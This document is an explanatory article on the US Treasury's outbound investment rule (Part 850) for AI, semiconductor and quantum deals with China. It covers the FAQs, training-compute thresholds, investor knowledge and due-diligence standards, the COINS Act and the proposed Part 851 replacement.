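# US Treasury guidance on the outbound investment rule for AI, semiconductor and quantum deals

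## The outbound investment rule and the standing of Treasury's guidance

The outbound investment rule is a US Treasury regulation that limits American investment in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology or artificial intelligence. It is Part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations and took effect on 2 January 2025. The rule forbids some deals and requires investors to report others to Treasury. The department calls the scheme the Outbound Investment Security Program. Because Treasury does not clear individual deals in advance, investors depend on its published interpretations of the regulation, chiefly a growing list of questions and answers (the FAQs).

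### Origins and purpose

The rule began with Executive Order 14105, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2023. He declared a national emergency over countries that seek advanced technologies for military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber purposes, named China (with Hong Kong and Macau) as the only country of concern, and directed the Treasury Secretary to set up a program. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Executive Order* page, Treasury issued an advance notice in August 2023, a full draft in June 2024 and the final rule on 28 October 2024, taking public comment after each of the first two.

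The case for the order was that American investors bring more than money. *Navigating the U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (Wolber and Bhavsar, 2026), a guide by two lawyers at Gibson Dunn, lists the other benefits Treasury had in mind: standing and prominence, help with management, introductions to investors and talent, access to markets, and easier access to further financing. Treasury calls these "intangible benefits", and they help explain what the rule covers. The rule does not cover a limited partner (a passive investor in a fund) who commits no more than $2 million to a foreign fund, because Treasury thinks such a small investor has little reason or opportunity to provide these benefits. The same idea can also widen the rule. FAQ III.5 of the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) considers an American who buys land in China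 so that a Chinese company can make more of a certain kind of chip there. The plan alone brings the purchase under the rule, even if it fails, because the intangible benefits are likely to reach the Chinese company anyway.

Treasury divides the deals it regulates into two tiers by how serious it considers the threat. A notifiable transaction involves activity that may contribute to a threat to national security, and a prohibited transaction involves activity that poses a "particularly acute" threat. Semiconductor and AI deals can fall into either tier, while regulated quantum deals are all prohibited. For AI, the tier depends on the system's intended use and how much computation was used to train it. Under FAQ I.10, a deal that would otherwise be notifiable becomes prohibited if the Chinese company is on one of several government blacklists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List.

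### The basic definitions

The rule binds US persons, who include citizens and permanent residents, entities organized under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. In FAQ VI.6, Treasury gives the example of a foreign company's employee, neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, who travels to the United States temporarily. The employee is a US person during the stay, but this does not make the employer one. A US company's foreign subsidiary is not a US person either, but the parent must take "all reasonable steps" to keep a subsidiary it controls from making prohibited deals, and must report any notifiable deals the subsidiary makes.

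The other party to the deal is a covered foreign person, and a company can qualify as one in two ways. It may have the necessary tie to China, such as a Chinese headquarters or Chinese ownership of half or more, and itself carry on one of the listed technology activities. Or it may be a company anywhere in the world that holds a stake in such businesses, if they account for more than half of its revenue, net income, capital expenditure or operating expenses. In Treasury's example, "Company N" draws 30 percent of its net income from one covered Chinese business and 21 percent from another, so it is a covered foreign person because the total is 51 percent. If the 30 percent were a share of capital expenditure instead, Company N would not be covered, because Treasury does not add percentages of different financial measures.

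Covered transactions, the types of deal that the rule reaches, include buying equity, buying debt that can convert into equity, converting that debt, lending on terms that carry equity-like rights, forming a joint venture, building or buying operations in China for a listed activity, and taking some limited-partner stakes in foreign funds. One investment can produce two covered transactions. In an example under FAQ III.1, a US person buys convertible debt in a Chinese company in the notifiable tier, reports the purchase, and has to report again when the debt converts into shares. Treasury explains in FAQ I.9 that licensing, consulting and procurement contracts are not covered unless someone uses them to evade the rule. This is a little surprising given the worry about intangible benefits, since a consultant can pass on managerial know-how without buying shares.

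### Who issues what, and what binds

The Office of Global Transactions runs the program. It is one of six offices within Treasury's Office of Investment Security, and ExecutiveGov's *Treasury Dept Finalizes Outbound Investment Security Program* described it as newly created when the final rule came out. Most of the other five serve the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the interagency body that screens investment coming into the country. According to CFIUS's *OIS Leadership Structure*, the Office of Global Transactions analyzes investors' notifications, watches the market for deals that investors failed to report or should not have made, and enforces the rule. The FAQs are issued in the name of the Treasury Department as a whole.

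The outbound program resembles CFIUS only in its place on the organization chart. CFIUS examines the transactions that parties file with it and decides what to do about each. Treasury says in FAQ I.6 that the outbound program does not work the same way. The department "will not conduct a case-by-case review of transactions", and the investor has "an obligation to determine" whether a deal is prohibited, notifiable or outside the rule. Treasury also does not publish a list of covered foreign persons to check a target against. An investor can ask the Secretary to exempt a particular deal on national interest grounds, but Treasury expects to grant exemptions "only in exceptional circumstances".

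An investor working alone therefore needs to know how much weight each official document carries. The executive order supplies the authority for the rule, under emergency powers that the President must renew every year and renewed in August 2025. The regulation at Part 850 binds investors, and a violation means a violation of its text. U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* contains the regulation and a long preamble in which the department explains its choices and responds to public comments. A preamble is good evidence of what an agency meant, but it does not enter the Code of Federal Regulations and does not bind in the way the rule's text does.

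The FAQs rank below all of these. Treasury can post a new one at any time without asking for comment. At the top of the document, it describes the answers as "general information to assist the public" and tells readers to consult the "full regulatory text and supplementary information" (the Federal Register's label for a preamble) when they evaluate a particular transaction. In practice the answers probably carry more weight than this suggests, because Treasury also investigates violations and seems very unlikely to pursue an investor who followed a published answer on the same facts. But Treasury repeatedly qualifies its conclusions with the words "absent additional facts", so an investor whose deal involves other facts cannot be sure that the answer still holds.

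### The four releases

Treasury prints a release date under each answer, so a reader can trace how the list grew. The first three releases produced 44 answers. The fourth added seven more, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP’s publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026).

| Release | New answers | What Treasury added |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2024 | 31 | The groundwork, three weeks before the rule took effect: purpose, definitions with worked examples, how to count training compute, due diligence before a deal, exemptions |
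| 17 January 2025 | 10 | Investments that reach a Chinese company through intermediaries; Americans who help direct deals at foreign firms; separate notifications for each US investor |
| 23 May 2025 | 3 | Banks that hold shares behind American Depositary Receipts or merely transfer funds; investors who buy such receipts |
| 23 December 2025 | 7 | Five answers on publicly traded securities; two on the new outbound investment statute |

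Treasury's guidance has shifted from explaining the rule's basic meaning toward questions about finance. The May 2025 release is entirely about banks and depositary receipts, which are US-traded certificates that represent shares in a foreign company. Treasury concluded that a bank has not acquired an interest in the Chinese company if it holds the underlying shares purely for its customers' benefit and cannot vote them or profit from them itself. A bank that only wires the money for someone else's covered transaction has not made one itself, even if it knows what the money is for.

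Treasury appears to have released no answers on Part 850 in 2026. Wolber and Bhavsar, writing in April, gave December 2025 as the date of the latest release. In October 2026, Treasury said it had released "more than 50" answers, which is consistent with the 51 in the table. It also issued a fact sheet with FAQs that month, but those explain a proposed replacement for the rule.

### How an FAQ changed the official reading

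The December 2025 answers on securities are the best test of what Treasury can do through an FAQ, because in one of them it abandoned a position it had taken in the preamble.

The rule has an exception for publicly traded securities. An American may buy shares in a listed Chinese chipmaker, on any country's exchange or over the counter, without reporting the purchase. The exception does not apply if the purchase gives the buyer rights beyond "standard minority shareholder protections", a phrase the regulation illustrates with six examples but does not define. In the preamble, Treasury took the view that a right to nominate directors went beyond those protections, even where Chinese law granted the right automatically.

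That view caused trouble because the statutory thresholds are low. McDermott Will & Schulte put them at 1 percent of the shares for companies incorporated in China, 2.5 percent for Hong Kong companies and 1 percent for companies listed in Taiwan. A fund that crossed a threshold would gain a right it had not sought and might never use, and could lose the exception as a result. Debevoise's *The Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) addresses its advice to investors who had curtailed their activity over the issue, which suggests that a passage outside the binding text had been affecting trades.

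Treasury withdrew the position in FAQ X.5. Simpson Thacher's *New Treasury Guidance Clarifies Publicly Traded Securities Exception to Outbound Rule* (2026) quotes the passage. A right to nominate a director, meaning to propose someone for election, now counts as a standard protection if it is "generally available to similarly situated shareholders" solely because of their minority holding. A right to appoint a director still does not count, even if every comparable shareholder has one. The distinction makes sense because shareholders can vote down a nominee but not an appointee.

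Lawyers differ slightly on why Treasury changed its position. Simpson Thacher attribute the change to further consideration, and Sidley's *Treasury Clarifies Outbound Investment Regulations with New FAQs on Publicly Traded Securities* (2026) says that Treasury changed its mind. Wolber and Bhavsar report that Treasury tied the change to updates in the Chinese statute, but add that the answer seems to apply more broadly. The broader reading looks correct on the wording that Simpson Thacher quote, because the test is whether similar shareholders have the same right, whatever country's law it comes from.

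Treasury changed its view of nomination rights without amending Part 850 or holding a comment period. An investor who follows the notice at the head of the FAQs and consults the preamble will still find the old view there, so on this point the FAQs are the document to follow.

The other four answers did less violence to the earlier texts:

- In FAQ X.1 Treasury extended the exception to follow-on offerings, in which a listed company issues more shares, provided that the new shares are interchangeable with those already trading. Underwriters who buy such shares can use the exception too.
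- FAQ X.2 covers convertible notes and similar instruments that can turn only into publicly traded shares, or into those shares and cash. The investor has to analyze the later conversion separately.
- FAQ X.3 repeats a point from the preamble, that helping with an initial public offering (IPO) is not a covered transaction if the helper acquires no interest in the company.
- FAQ X.4 concerns investors who sign up for shares before an IPO. They may rely on the exception if the shares are already publicly traded when they acquire them, whatever the date of the agreement.

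Treasury's IPO answer settled most of a question the rule had left open. Commenters had asked Treasury to address the point in the regulation, and McDermott Will & Schulte note that it declined. Cautious lawyers then assumed that the exception covered no IPO purchases. They now have somewhat less reason to worry, but Wolber and Bhavsar point out that Treasury never defined when a listing occurs, and investors in some markets may receive their shares slightly before trading opens. An underwriter that takes shares before they trade remains exposed.

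All of this either helped investors or left their position unchanged, so nobody had much reason to object to the method. Treasury could just as easily post a reversal that hurt investors, but it would be harder to enforce because an investor facing a penalty could argue that the regulation's text had never supported the stricter reading.

### The new statute and the proposed replacement

The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (the COINS Act) became law on 18 December 2025, five days before the December answers, as part of the annual defense authorization act. It gave the program a basis in statute, in a new Title VIII of the Defense Production Act (sections 4581 to 4589 of title 50 of the US Code). Until then the program had rested on an executive order that any president could revoke. The Act gives Treasury 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to issue new regulations. It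 also adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro government to the countries covered, and supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies.

One provision addresses the gap that the FAQs have been filling. As Wolber and Bhavsar describe it, Treasury would have to either let parties ask in confidence whether a deal would fall under the program or publish anonymized guidance of that kind. The answers would not be binding, but an investor with a difficult case could ask the department about it, which the present arrangement does not offer.

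Treasury published its draft of the new regulations, Part 851, on 22 October 2026, and comments close on 7 December. The draft keeps the two tiers and, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), carries over definitions and concepts from Part 850 where the statute allows. The biggest changes are to scope. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) highlights a new prohibition covering biotechnology, which Treasury added under a power in the Act, and a ban on investing in covered companies that develop any AI system. Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) reports that the draft would apply only to investments above $50,000.

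Part 850 is still in force. In FAQs XI.1 and XI.2, Treasury told investors that the COINS Act did not alter the existing rule and that they should keep complying with it until new regulations replace it. Treasury proposes to add applicability dates to Part 850 so that, even after it is replaced, it still governs what investors did while it was in force. Part 850 and the FAQs explaining it will remain the relevant guidance for deals that closed in 2025 or 2026.

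## How the guidance classifies AI, semiconductor and quantum deals

Part 850 covers a Chinese company because of particular work it does, and that work also determines whether an American may invest in it. Section 850.217 lists the activities that make a deal notifiable, and section 850.224 lists those that make it prohibited. An engineer could apply most of the chip and quantum entries using a product's data sheet. The AI entries are harder to apply because they depend on a system's purpose and the computation used to train it. Most of Treasury's answers about technology concern the AI entries.

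### The AI tests

The definition of an AI system is very broad, seemingly enough to include software that recommends restaurants. In FAQ II.1, the U.S. Treasury summarizes it as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". But developing an AI system matters under Part 850 only if the system also meets one of the tests in sections 850.217(d) and 850.224(j)–(k), which the law firm Pillsbury lists side by side in a chart of the current rule.

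| Test | Notifiable | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Designed for such a use, but not exclusively, and not intended for it | Designed exclusively for such a use, or intended for it by the developer |
| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots | Intended for such a use | No separate ban |
| Training compute, most systems | Above 10²³ operations | Above 10²⁵ operations |
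| Training compute, mainly biological sequence data | Above 10²³ operations | Above 10²⁴ operations |

For the sensitive uses in the top row, an investment is banned if the company designed the system exclusively for such a use or intends it for one. Suppose a company designs face-recognition software both for airline boarding gates and for police who monitor crowds. The design is not exclusive, but an investment is still prohibited because the company intends the police to use the software for mass surveillance. If the company has since given up on police customers and intends the same software only for airlines, the investment is notifiable but not prohibited (assuming modest training compute). CSET's *Scoping AI for National Security*, an analysis from a research center at Georgetown University, describes a 2023 Treasury plan aimed at systems used "exclusively" or "primarily" for these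 purposes. Under the final rule, intending the system for such a purpose is enough, even if that is not its main use.

The regulation refers to a "government intelligence or mass-surveillance end use". Treasury clarified in FAQ IV.3 that "government" applies only to intelligence, so mass surveillance counts whether or not the customer is a government. A company that tracks shoppers through hundreds of malls for advertisers could therefore fall under the rule. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, carries a summary of the 2024 draft that lists the rule's examples of suspect features, including image recognition, location tracking and the mining of text, audio or video. Plenty of consumer apps have at least one of these. Treasury does not explain in any of the FAQs how many people a system must watch before the surveillance is "mass".

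The robotics test is also open to interpretation. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, a note by the research firm's Reva Goujon and Juliana Bouchaud, points out that Part 850 never defined "control of robotic systems". A cautious investor would probably report a deal with a warehouse-robot maker that writes its own control software. Caution adds little burden here because intended use for robotics only triggers a notification requirement.

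### What counts as developing an AI system

The tests apply to companies that develop AI systems, not to those that only use them. Development covers any stage before serial production. Under FAQ II.1, it also includes "substantive modifications" of someone else's model, such as removing its security measures or safeguards. A small company can therefore become a developer without training its own model, for example by downloading a free model, removing the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and offering the result to customers.

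According to LexBlog, the regulation also excludes customizing, configuring or fine-tuning a third party's model strictly for a company's own internal, non-commercial use. Treasury left this exclusion out of FAQ II.1. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a narrower job. The exclusion could cover a bank that tunes a downloaded model to answer its employees' questions about leave, but not a software company that tunes the same model and sells access to it. The software company might still argue that its changes were too slight to be substantive. Treasury has not explained how much change counts as substantive.

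For the end-use tests, Treasury treats adaptations, derivatives and successors as distinct systems, because a later version may have a different purpose from an earlier one. The civilian successor to a military planning tool, for example, does not fall under the military test just because its predecessor did. But Treasury limited this answer to end uses. If a company used 9×10²⁴ operations to train version one of a model and then trained it for another 1.5×10²⁴ to make version two, Treasury's method for counting compute points to a total of 1.05×10²⁵, which is over the threshold for a ban. If the count restarted with each version, the company could stay in the notifiable tier indefinitely by training in installments.

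### How to count training compute

A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach the notification threshold of 10²³ operations in about 28 hours and the ban threshold of 10²⁵ in just under four months. LexBlog reports that Treasury considered levels of 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ in its 2024 draft and chose the lowest for notification. A low threshold makes sense for that tier because Treasury learns about more deals and the investor may still go ahead. Americans may finance systems between the two thresholds if they report the deal. The limit is lower for biological systems, presumably because a model of DNA or protein sequences can be dangerous at a smaller size than a general-purpose chatbot.

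In FAQ IV.1, Treasury tells the investor to count all the computational operations "required to train a given AI system", both integer and floating-point. If the system combines smaller, previously trained models, the investor adds the operations used to train every component. If a developer builds one model by transferring knowledge from another, the investor counts the training of both. In this kind of transfer, called distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a large "teacher" model. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute, so its own training compute would understate what it can do.

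Two invented cases show how much the method matters:

- A company merges three models, each of which took 4×10²² operations. None of them reaches 10²³ alone. The merged system counts as 3 × 4×10²² = 1.2×10²³, so an investment in the company becomes notifiable.
- A company spends 6×10²³ operations on a student model and teaches it with a model that took 9.5×10²⁴. The total is 0.6×10²⁴ + 9.5×10²⁴ = 1.01×10²⁵, so an investment in the company is prohibited.

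In the second case, each model judged by itself would make an investment notifiable but not prohibited. Oddly, if a different company owns the large teacher model, an American may invest in that company but must notify Treasury, and may not invest in the company with the small model.

For a real system, an investor can often estimate the total from figures that the developer publishes. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from) and then by six. The six stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out the corrections. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 language model a week before Part 850 took effect. Its technical report gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion tokens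 of training text. The calculation uses the active parameters:

6 × (3.7×10¹⁰) × (1.48×10¹³) ≈ 3.3×10²⁴ operations

V3's total is 33 times the notification threshold and a third of the threshold for a ban. An investor who mistakenly counted all 671 billion parameters would get about 6×10²⁵ and conclude that V3 was well above the threshold for a ban. DeepSeek also reported using a model from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason. Even if that model took as much computation as V3, the combined total would be about 6.6×10²⁴, still below 10²⁵. Based on V3 alone, an investment in DeepSeek would therefore have been notifiable rather than prohibited. The company's other models could change that, since one system above the higher threshold is enough for a ban.

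### What the counting answer leaves open

FAQ IV.1 is only a few sentences long and does not address abandoned training runs or the many small experiments that AI developers routinely run before the main training run. Treasury's phrase "required to train" suggests that an investor may leave out a failed run that contributed nothing to the finished model. It is less clear whether the investor may leave out the experiments, because the developer may have needed them to choose the final design.

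FAQ IV.1 also does not specify whether the computation used to train a base model counts once or twice when the teacher and student models both start from it, as many do. Counting it once seems more consistent with adding up the computation a system required, since the developer performed those operations only once, but a company near the threshold would still want clarification.

Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, creates a bigger difficulty. Writing the text takes computation, which a developer may or may not count as part of training. Learning from the text may also amount to a transfer of knowledge, in which case the investor has to include all the computation that went into the model that wrote it. In practice, synthetic data and distillation overlap.

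The difference can determine whether a deal is prohibited when the teacher model belongs to an unrelated company. For example, a Chinese startup might use 5×10²² operations to train a small model on answers from an American chatbot that took 2×10²⁵ operations to train. If the chatbot's training compute counts, the investment is prohibited. Otherwise, the startup is below every compute threshold, and the investor need not report anything on that ground. FAQ IV.1 contains no exception for teacher models trained by another company, so the literal reading favors counting the chatbot's compute. But AI companies often keep the training compute of their leading models secret, and the startup may not know the figure.

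The biological limit applies to training that uses "primarily biological sequence data", but Treasury has not explained whether to measure the biological share by the amount of data or by the computation used to train on it. The two measures could give different results for a system that joins a protein model to a general language model.

### Chips and quantum technology

The semiconductor list gives much more technical detail. It bans investment in companies at the advanced end of the industry and requires notice of investments in the rest of chip design, fabrication and packaging.

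| Activity | Prohibited | Notifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Developing or producing it | None |
| Manufacturing equipment | Developing or producing front-end equipment for volume chip fabrication, equipment for volume advanced packaging, or items made exclusively for extreme ultraviolet lithography | None |
| Chip design | Chips that reach the performance limits in export-control entry 3A090.a, or that operate at or below 4.5 kelvin | Any other chip |
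| Chip fabrication | Logic chips at 16/14 nanometers or less or with non-planar transistors; flash memory (NAND) with 128 or more layers; working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometers or less; gallium-based, graphene or carbon-nanotube chips; chips for 4.5 kelvin or below | Any other chip |
| Chip packaging | Advanced packaging, which stacks or closely joins several chips | Any other packaging |
| Supercomputers | Developing, installing, selling or producing machines above a set speed within a set volume | None |
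| Quantum computers | Developing one, or producing critical components such as a dilution refrigerator | None |
| Quantum sensors | Developing or producing them for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | None |
| Quantum networks and communications | Developing or producing them to link quantum computers, for secure communications, or for the sensitive uses above | None |

A company has to "engage in" one of these activities to become a covered foreign person. Treasury explains in FAQ II.3 that the phrase is shorthand for the verbs in the lists, such as designs, fabricates, packages, develops and produces. Buying an item is not enough by itself. For example, a Chinese cloud provider does not engage in chip design or fabrication by buying large numbers of advanced AI chips, nor does a laboratory develop a quantum computer by buying one.

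Coverage depends on the activity as well as the product. The list includes selling a sufficiently powerful supercomputer, but not selling a chip that someone else made. The company must also carry out the activity itself. In one of the U.S. Treasury's examples, a Chinese parent engages in a covered activity but its wholly owned subsidiary does not. The parent's activity does not make the subsidiary a covered foreign person "absent additional facts".

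The word "engagement" also appears in the rule on buying land and other assets in China, where it includes expanding an existing activity. In FAQ III.5, an American buys land so that a Chinese chipmaker can produce more gallium-based chips at lower cost. Treasury counts this expansion as engagement even though the chipmaker already makes such chips. It calls the purchase a covered transaction without naming its tier, but fabrication of gallium-based chips is on the prohibited list, so the American could not lawfully buy the land. The entry on that list sets no minimum performance and does not distinguish between military and civilian uses. Gallium compounds work well at high frequencies and voltages, which makes them useful in both military radar and phone chargers.

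An exception lets a US parent fund a foreign subsidiary it controls so that the subsidiary can maintain a covered activity it began before 2 January 2025. In Treasury's example, the parent lends the subsidiary money to help it through a difficult market and acquires an interest in its profits. The deal is excepted even though the subsidiary is a covered foreign person.

### The proposed ban on AI investment

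Proposed Part 851, published in the Federal Register on 26 October 2026 as document 2026-21786, would abandon the whole structure of AI tests. The draft would prohibit investment in a covered foreign person that develops any "super intelligence system", or "SI system". Wiseman and Tang report that this is President Trump's favored term for AI in general, although "superintelligence" is also a term for machines far more capable than people. Rhodium Group reads the new definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), industrial and humanoid robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

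Law firms describe the size of the change differently. Wiley calls the changes to the scope of covered technology "modest" in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), although it ranks the AI restrictions among the most significant. WilmerHale considers the draft "significantly more restrictive" on AI. WilmerHale's description fits better, at least for small companies. Today, an American who invests in a Chinese developer of a low-compute shopping assistant normally doesn't have to report the deal, but under the draft the same deal would be illegal unless an exception applied.

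According to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), the statute authorizes the Secretary to set technical parameters for prohibited and notifiable technology in each sector, including AI, so Treasury could have kept numerical thresholds or chosen new ones. Secretary Scott Bessent presented the draft as a way to strengthen the existing program against the country's adversaries. Rhodium Group attributes the end of the compute tests to the fact that AI changes too quickly for any single benchmark to distinguish advanced models for long.

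That explanation is persuasive but incomplete. Developers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less computation, so increasingly capable systems can stay under a fixed limit. Training budgets also grow, so systems that are ordinary for their time end up above it. Treasury could raise or lower the limit, but neither change would correct both errors. With a ban on every AI system, investors also don't have to resolve questions about teacher models and synthetic data. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gave Wiseman and Tang a more general reason to screen outbound investment, which is that capital can speed up military-relevant capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can".

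The case for thresholds is that they confine the rule to the systems most likely to matter. In comments on the 2024 draft, the US-China Business Council, a trade group for American companies, urged the government to "act with restraint regarding any future expansions," consult the public and apply changes only to later deals (USCBC 2024). Treasury has opened the new draft to comment, and Wiley notes that it is not retroactive, but a ban on all AI developers is hard to call restrained. Part 850's broad definition of AI does little harm because the tests filter out most systems. Without them, a Chinese delivery company that writes its own route-planning software could be off limits to private American investors.

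A flat ban would also end most of the notices through which Treasury learns about smaller Chinese AI companies, because investors do not report deals they are forbidden to make. A ban limited to sensitive uses and very large systems, with notification for all other AI developers, would have kept that information and avoided most of the difficult counting. If the flat ban survives, disputes over what counts as developing a system will probably replace disputes over compute, and the exclusion for internal fine-tuning will matter far more than it does now.

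The draft keeps and extends both tiers for semiconductors. Rhodium Group lists new prohibitions on high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside AI processors), radiation-hardened chips, inputs for deep ultraviolet lithography, and optical components for AI data centers. Coverage of compound semiconductors would expand beyond gallium-based fabrication to development work on silicon carbide and other materials. Notification would apply to any other chip, including testing and assembly, and to equipment for older manufacturing processes. Quantum technology remains a covered sector, while supercomputing, which Part 850 lists among the chip activities, becomes its own sector. A notifiable deal would also become prohibited if the target were on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies, which Part 850 does not use.

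## What an investor is treated as knowing

Most duties under Part 850 depend on what the investor knew at the time of the deal. An American who buys a stake in a Chinese AI company has made a covered transaction only if they knew the facts that bring the company under the rule. But the regulation defines "knowledge" broadly enough that it can include facts the investor never learned.

### The three forms of knowledge

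The definition in US Treasury's *§ 850.216* (2024) has three branches. Each of them could apply to an investor who is looking at a startup with a large AI model:

- **Actual knowledge** that a fact exists or is "substantially certain to occur". The founder shows the investor records of a training run above the notification threshold.
- **Awareness of a high probability** that a fact exists or will come about. The investor has seen no records but knows that the startup rented thousands of advanced chips for a year.
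- **Reason to know** that a fact exists. The startup published the size of the training run in a technical report, and the investor did not read it.

Careless investors can be treated as knowing a fact because they had reason to know it. In FAQ I.7, the U.S. Treasury warns that someone who fails to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" before a deal may be responsible for what the inquiry would have revealed.

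The same standard protects investors who make a proper inquiry. Under FAQ V.2, they may go ahead with a deal if they find no reason to think the target is covered, even if it was doing covered work on the day of the deal. An American could therefore lawfully finance a developer of military AI that hid its work well enough. That is generous for a national security program, but the alternative would be to punish investors for facts they had no way to discover.

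### What counts as a proper inquiry

Treasury looks at all the circumstances of a deal, including seven factors in section 850.104(c). They fall into three groups.

| Group | What Treasury considers |
|---|---|
| Dealings with the target | The questions the investor asked; the contractual assurances the investor obtained or tried to obtain |
| Information from elsewhere | Efforts to obtain available non-public information; public information, and whether it agrees with what the investor heard; use of public and commercial databases |
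| The investor's response | Whether the investor purposefully avoided learning something; whether there were warning signs, such as evasive answers or a refusal to give assurances |

Treasury does not weight the factors or set a minimum number of checks. In FAQ V.2, it says it wanted a framework for many kinds of transaction rather than one prescribed procedure. A small investor may therefore be able to do less than a large bank, but Treasury does not say how much less.

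### Checking a target's training compute

Training compute is hard for an investor to verify because the target usually holds the best evidence, a record of which chips ran and for how long. Suppose an American fund is considering investing in a Chinese startup that reports using 8.4×10²² operations to train its only model, slightly below the 10²³ at which a deal becomes notifiable. The fund should ask how the startup calculated the figure and whether it built the model from any others. It can also check the answer against public data. If the technical report gives 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text, the usual approximation (6 × parameters × tokens) gives 6 × (7×10⁹) × (2×10¹²) = 8.4×10²², which matches the reported figure.

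Now suppose the startup advertises 4 trillion tokens on its website. The estimate doubles to about 1.7×10²³, and the deal looks notifiable. There may be an innocent explanation. For example, the startup may have collected 4 trillion tokens but trained on only half of them, which its records could confirm. If the founders avoid the fund's questions, the fund has a warning sign as well as a contradiction, and Treasury could then conclude that it had reason to know the true figure.

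The fund might also ask for a warranty, a contractual promise that a stated fact is true. Such clauses are common enough that the LSTA, the trade association for the US loan market, offers its members sample provisions in *Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026). But the U.S. Treasury says in FAQ V.3 that a warranty does not provide a "safe harbor", or guaranteed protection. It can help to show that the investor had no reason to know, if the investor has no other relevant information and sees no warning signs.

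This makes sense because a warranty is only the target's own statement, although a false one may expose the target to a claim for damages. If a warranty were enough, investors could get one and stop asking questions. In the example, a warranty that the model used less than 10²³ operations would not explain the 4 trillion tokens mentioned on the website.

A startup may also be unable to answer, for example if it trained its model on the output of another company's chatbot and that company keeps the compute figure secret. Treasury counts "non-responses" as possible warning signs without distinguishing a company that refuses to answer from one that can't. It accepts in FAQ V.3 that some information is difficult to obtain and suggests warranties, but a startup that doesn't know the figure can't sensibly vouch for it. Treasury doesn't specify when an investor with no questions left to ask should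 abandon the deal.

An investor who is unsure whether a deal is notifiable can report it to be safe. But near 10²⁵ operations, where the ban begins for most systems, the deal may be prohibited, and reporting it would not make it lawful.

### Evidence of intentions

The AI end-use tests depend on what the target intends, which no database records. Treasury says in FAQ IV.2 that investors may learn this in meetings before the deal. If a founder tells a fund that the company plans to sell its face-recognition software to police for monitoring crowds, the fund knows about the surveillance use even if the brochure mentions only airports. A fund can't protect itself by avoiding the subject of customers, since purposeful avoidance counts against it. Careful notes of these meetings could later help or hurt an investor.

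Sometimes the investor's own intentions matter, such as when an American buys land or a factory in China. The U.S. Treasury looks for evidence of them in business plans, board presentations, pitches to other investors, and correspondence with the target or a government. In one example, an American buys a factory that does no covered work, but has already studied how to convert it and borrowed against the income expected from the covered work. The purchase is covered from the start because the study and the loan are evidence that the buyer planned the conversion.

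### Money that passes through other companies

If a target might be covered because of its stakes in Chinese businesses, FAQ V.4 tells the investor to ask the target what those businesses do and what they contribute to its finances, and to check the answers against databases. Treasury does not necessarily expect a separate inquiry into every company in which the target has an interest, which would be nearly impossible if the target were a conglomerate with hundreds of subsidiaries.

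Even if the target is not covered, the investment can still be covered indirectly if the investor knows that the money is meant for a covered company. Two examples under FAQ III.4 show how little can separate the cases:

- **Example 4.2.** An American buys shares in Company A, which is not Chinese and does not depend on its covered Chinese subsidiaries enough to be covered itself. The American knows about the subsidiaries but has no reason to think that the money is for them. The purchase is not an indirect covered transaction.
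- **Example 4.3.** The facts are the same, except that Company A's prospectus mentions funding those subsidiaries among the purposes of the offering. The purchase is covered.

The money might end up in the same place in both cases, since a company can move the cash it raises among its subsidiaries. Treasury bases the distinction on what the investor could tell about the money's purpose, which an investor can at least check. Many companies raise money for "general corporate purposes", and Treasury gives no example for that phrase. An investor who read it and had no other indication of the purpose would probably be closer to Example 4.2. Adding more intermediaries does not help an investor who knows where the money is going.

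An American's investment in a foreign fund can become covered because of a deal the fund makes later. In Example 1.2, an American becomes a limited partner in a fund that has not yet bought anything. Its prospectus promises investments in leading AI companies, including some in China. A year after it finishes raising money, the fund makes a deal that would be covered if an American made it. The limited partner's original investment is then covered too, because the prospectus gave the partner reason to know that such a deal was likely. If the fund's deal is of a prohibited kind, the partner's investment is prohibited too, although the partner may have had no say in choosing the deal.

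A contractual promise can protect a limited partner more than it can a direct investor, because Part 850 has an exception for a limited partner who obtains a binding assurance that the fund will not use the partner's capital for deals the rule covers.

### When the target changes its business

Treasury judges an investor's knowledge as of the time of the transaction. An American who buys into a Chinese video game maker does not have to watch the company afterwards in case it starts designing chips. In FAQ III.3, Treasury says it does not intend to require monitoring after the deal closes.

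If the American investor already knew that the target would move into chips, the original deal was covered. It is less clear whether the deal was covered if the investor merely should have known. The "reason to know" branch of the definition of knowledge mentions only a fact's existence, while the other branches also include future events. Yet in FAQ III.3 Treasury asks whether the investor "had or should have had" an awareness that a future change was highly probable. That seems to stretch the text, and an investor could reasonably dispute it. It is safer to ask the target about its plans.

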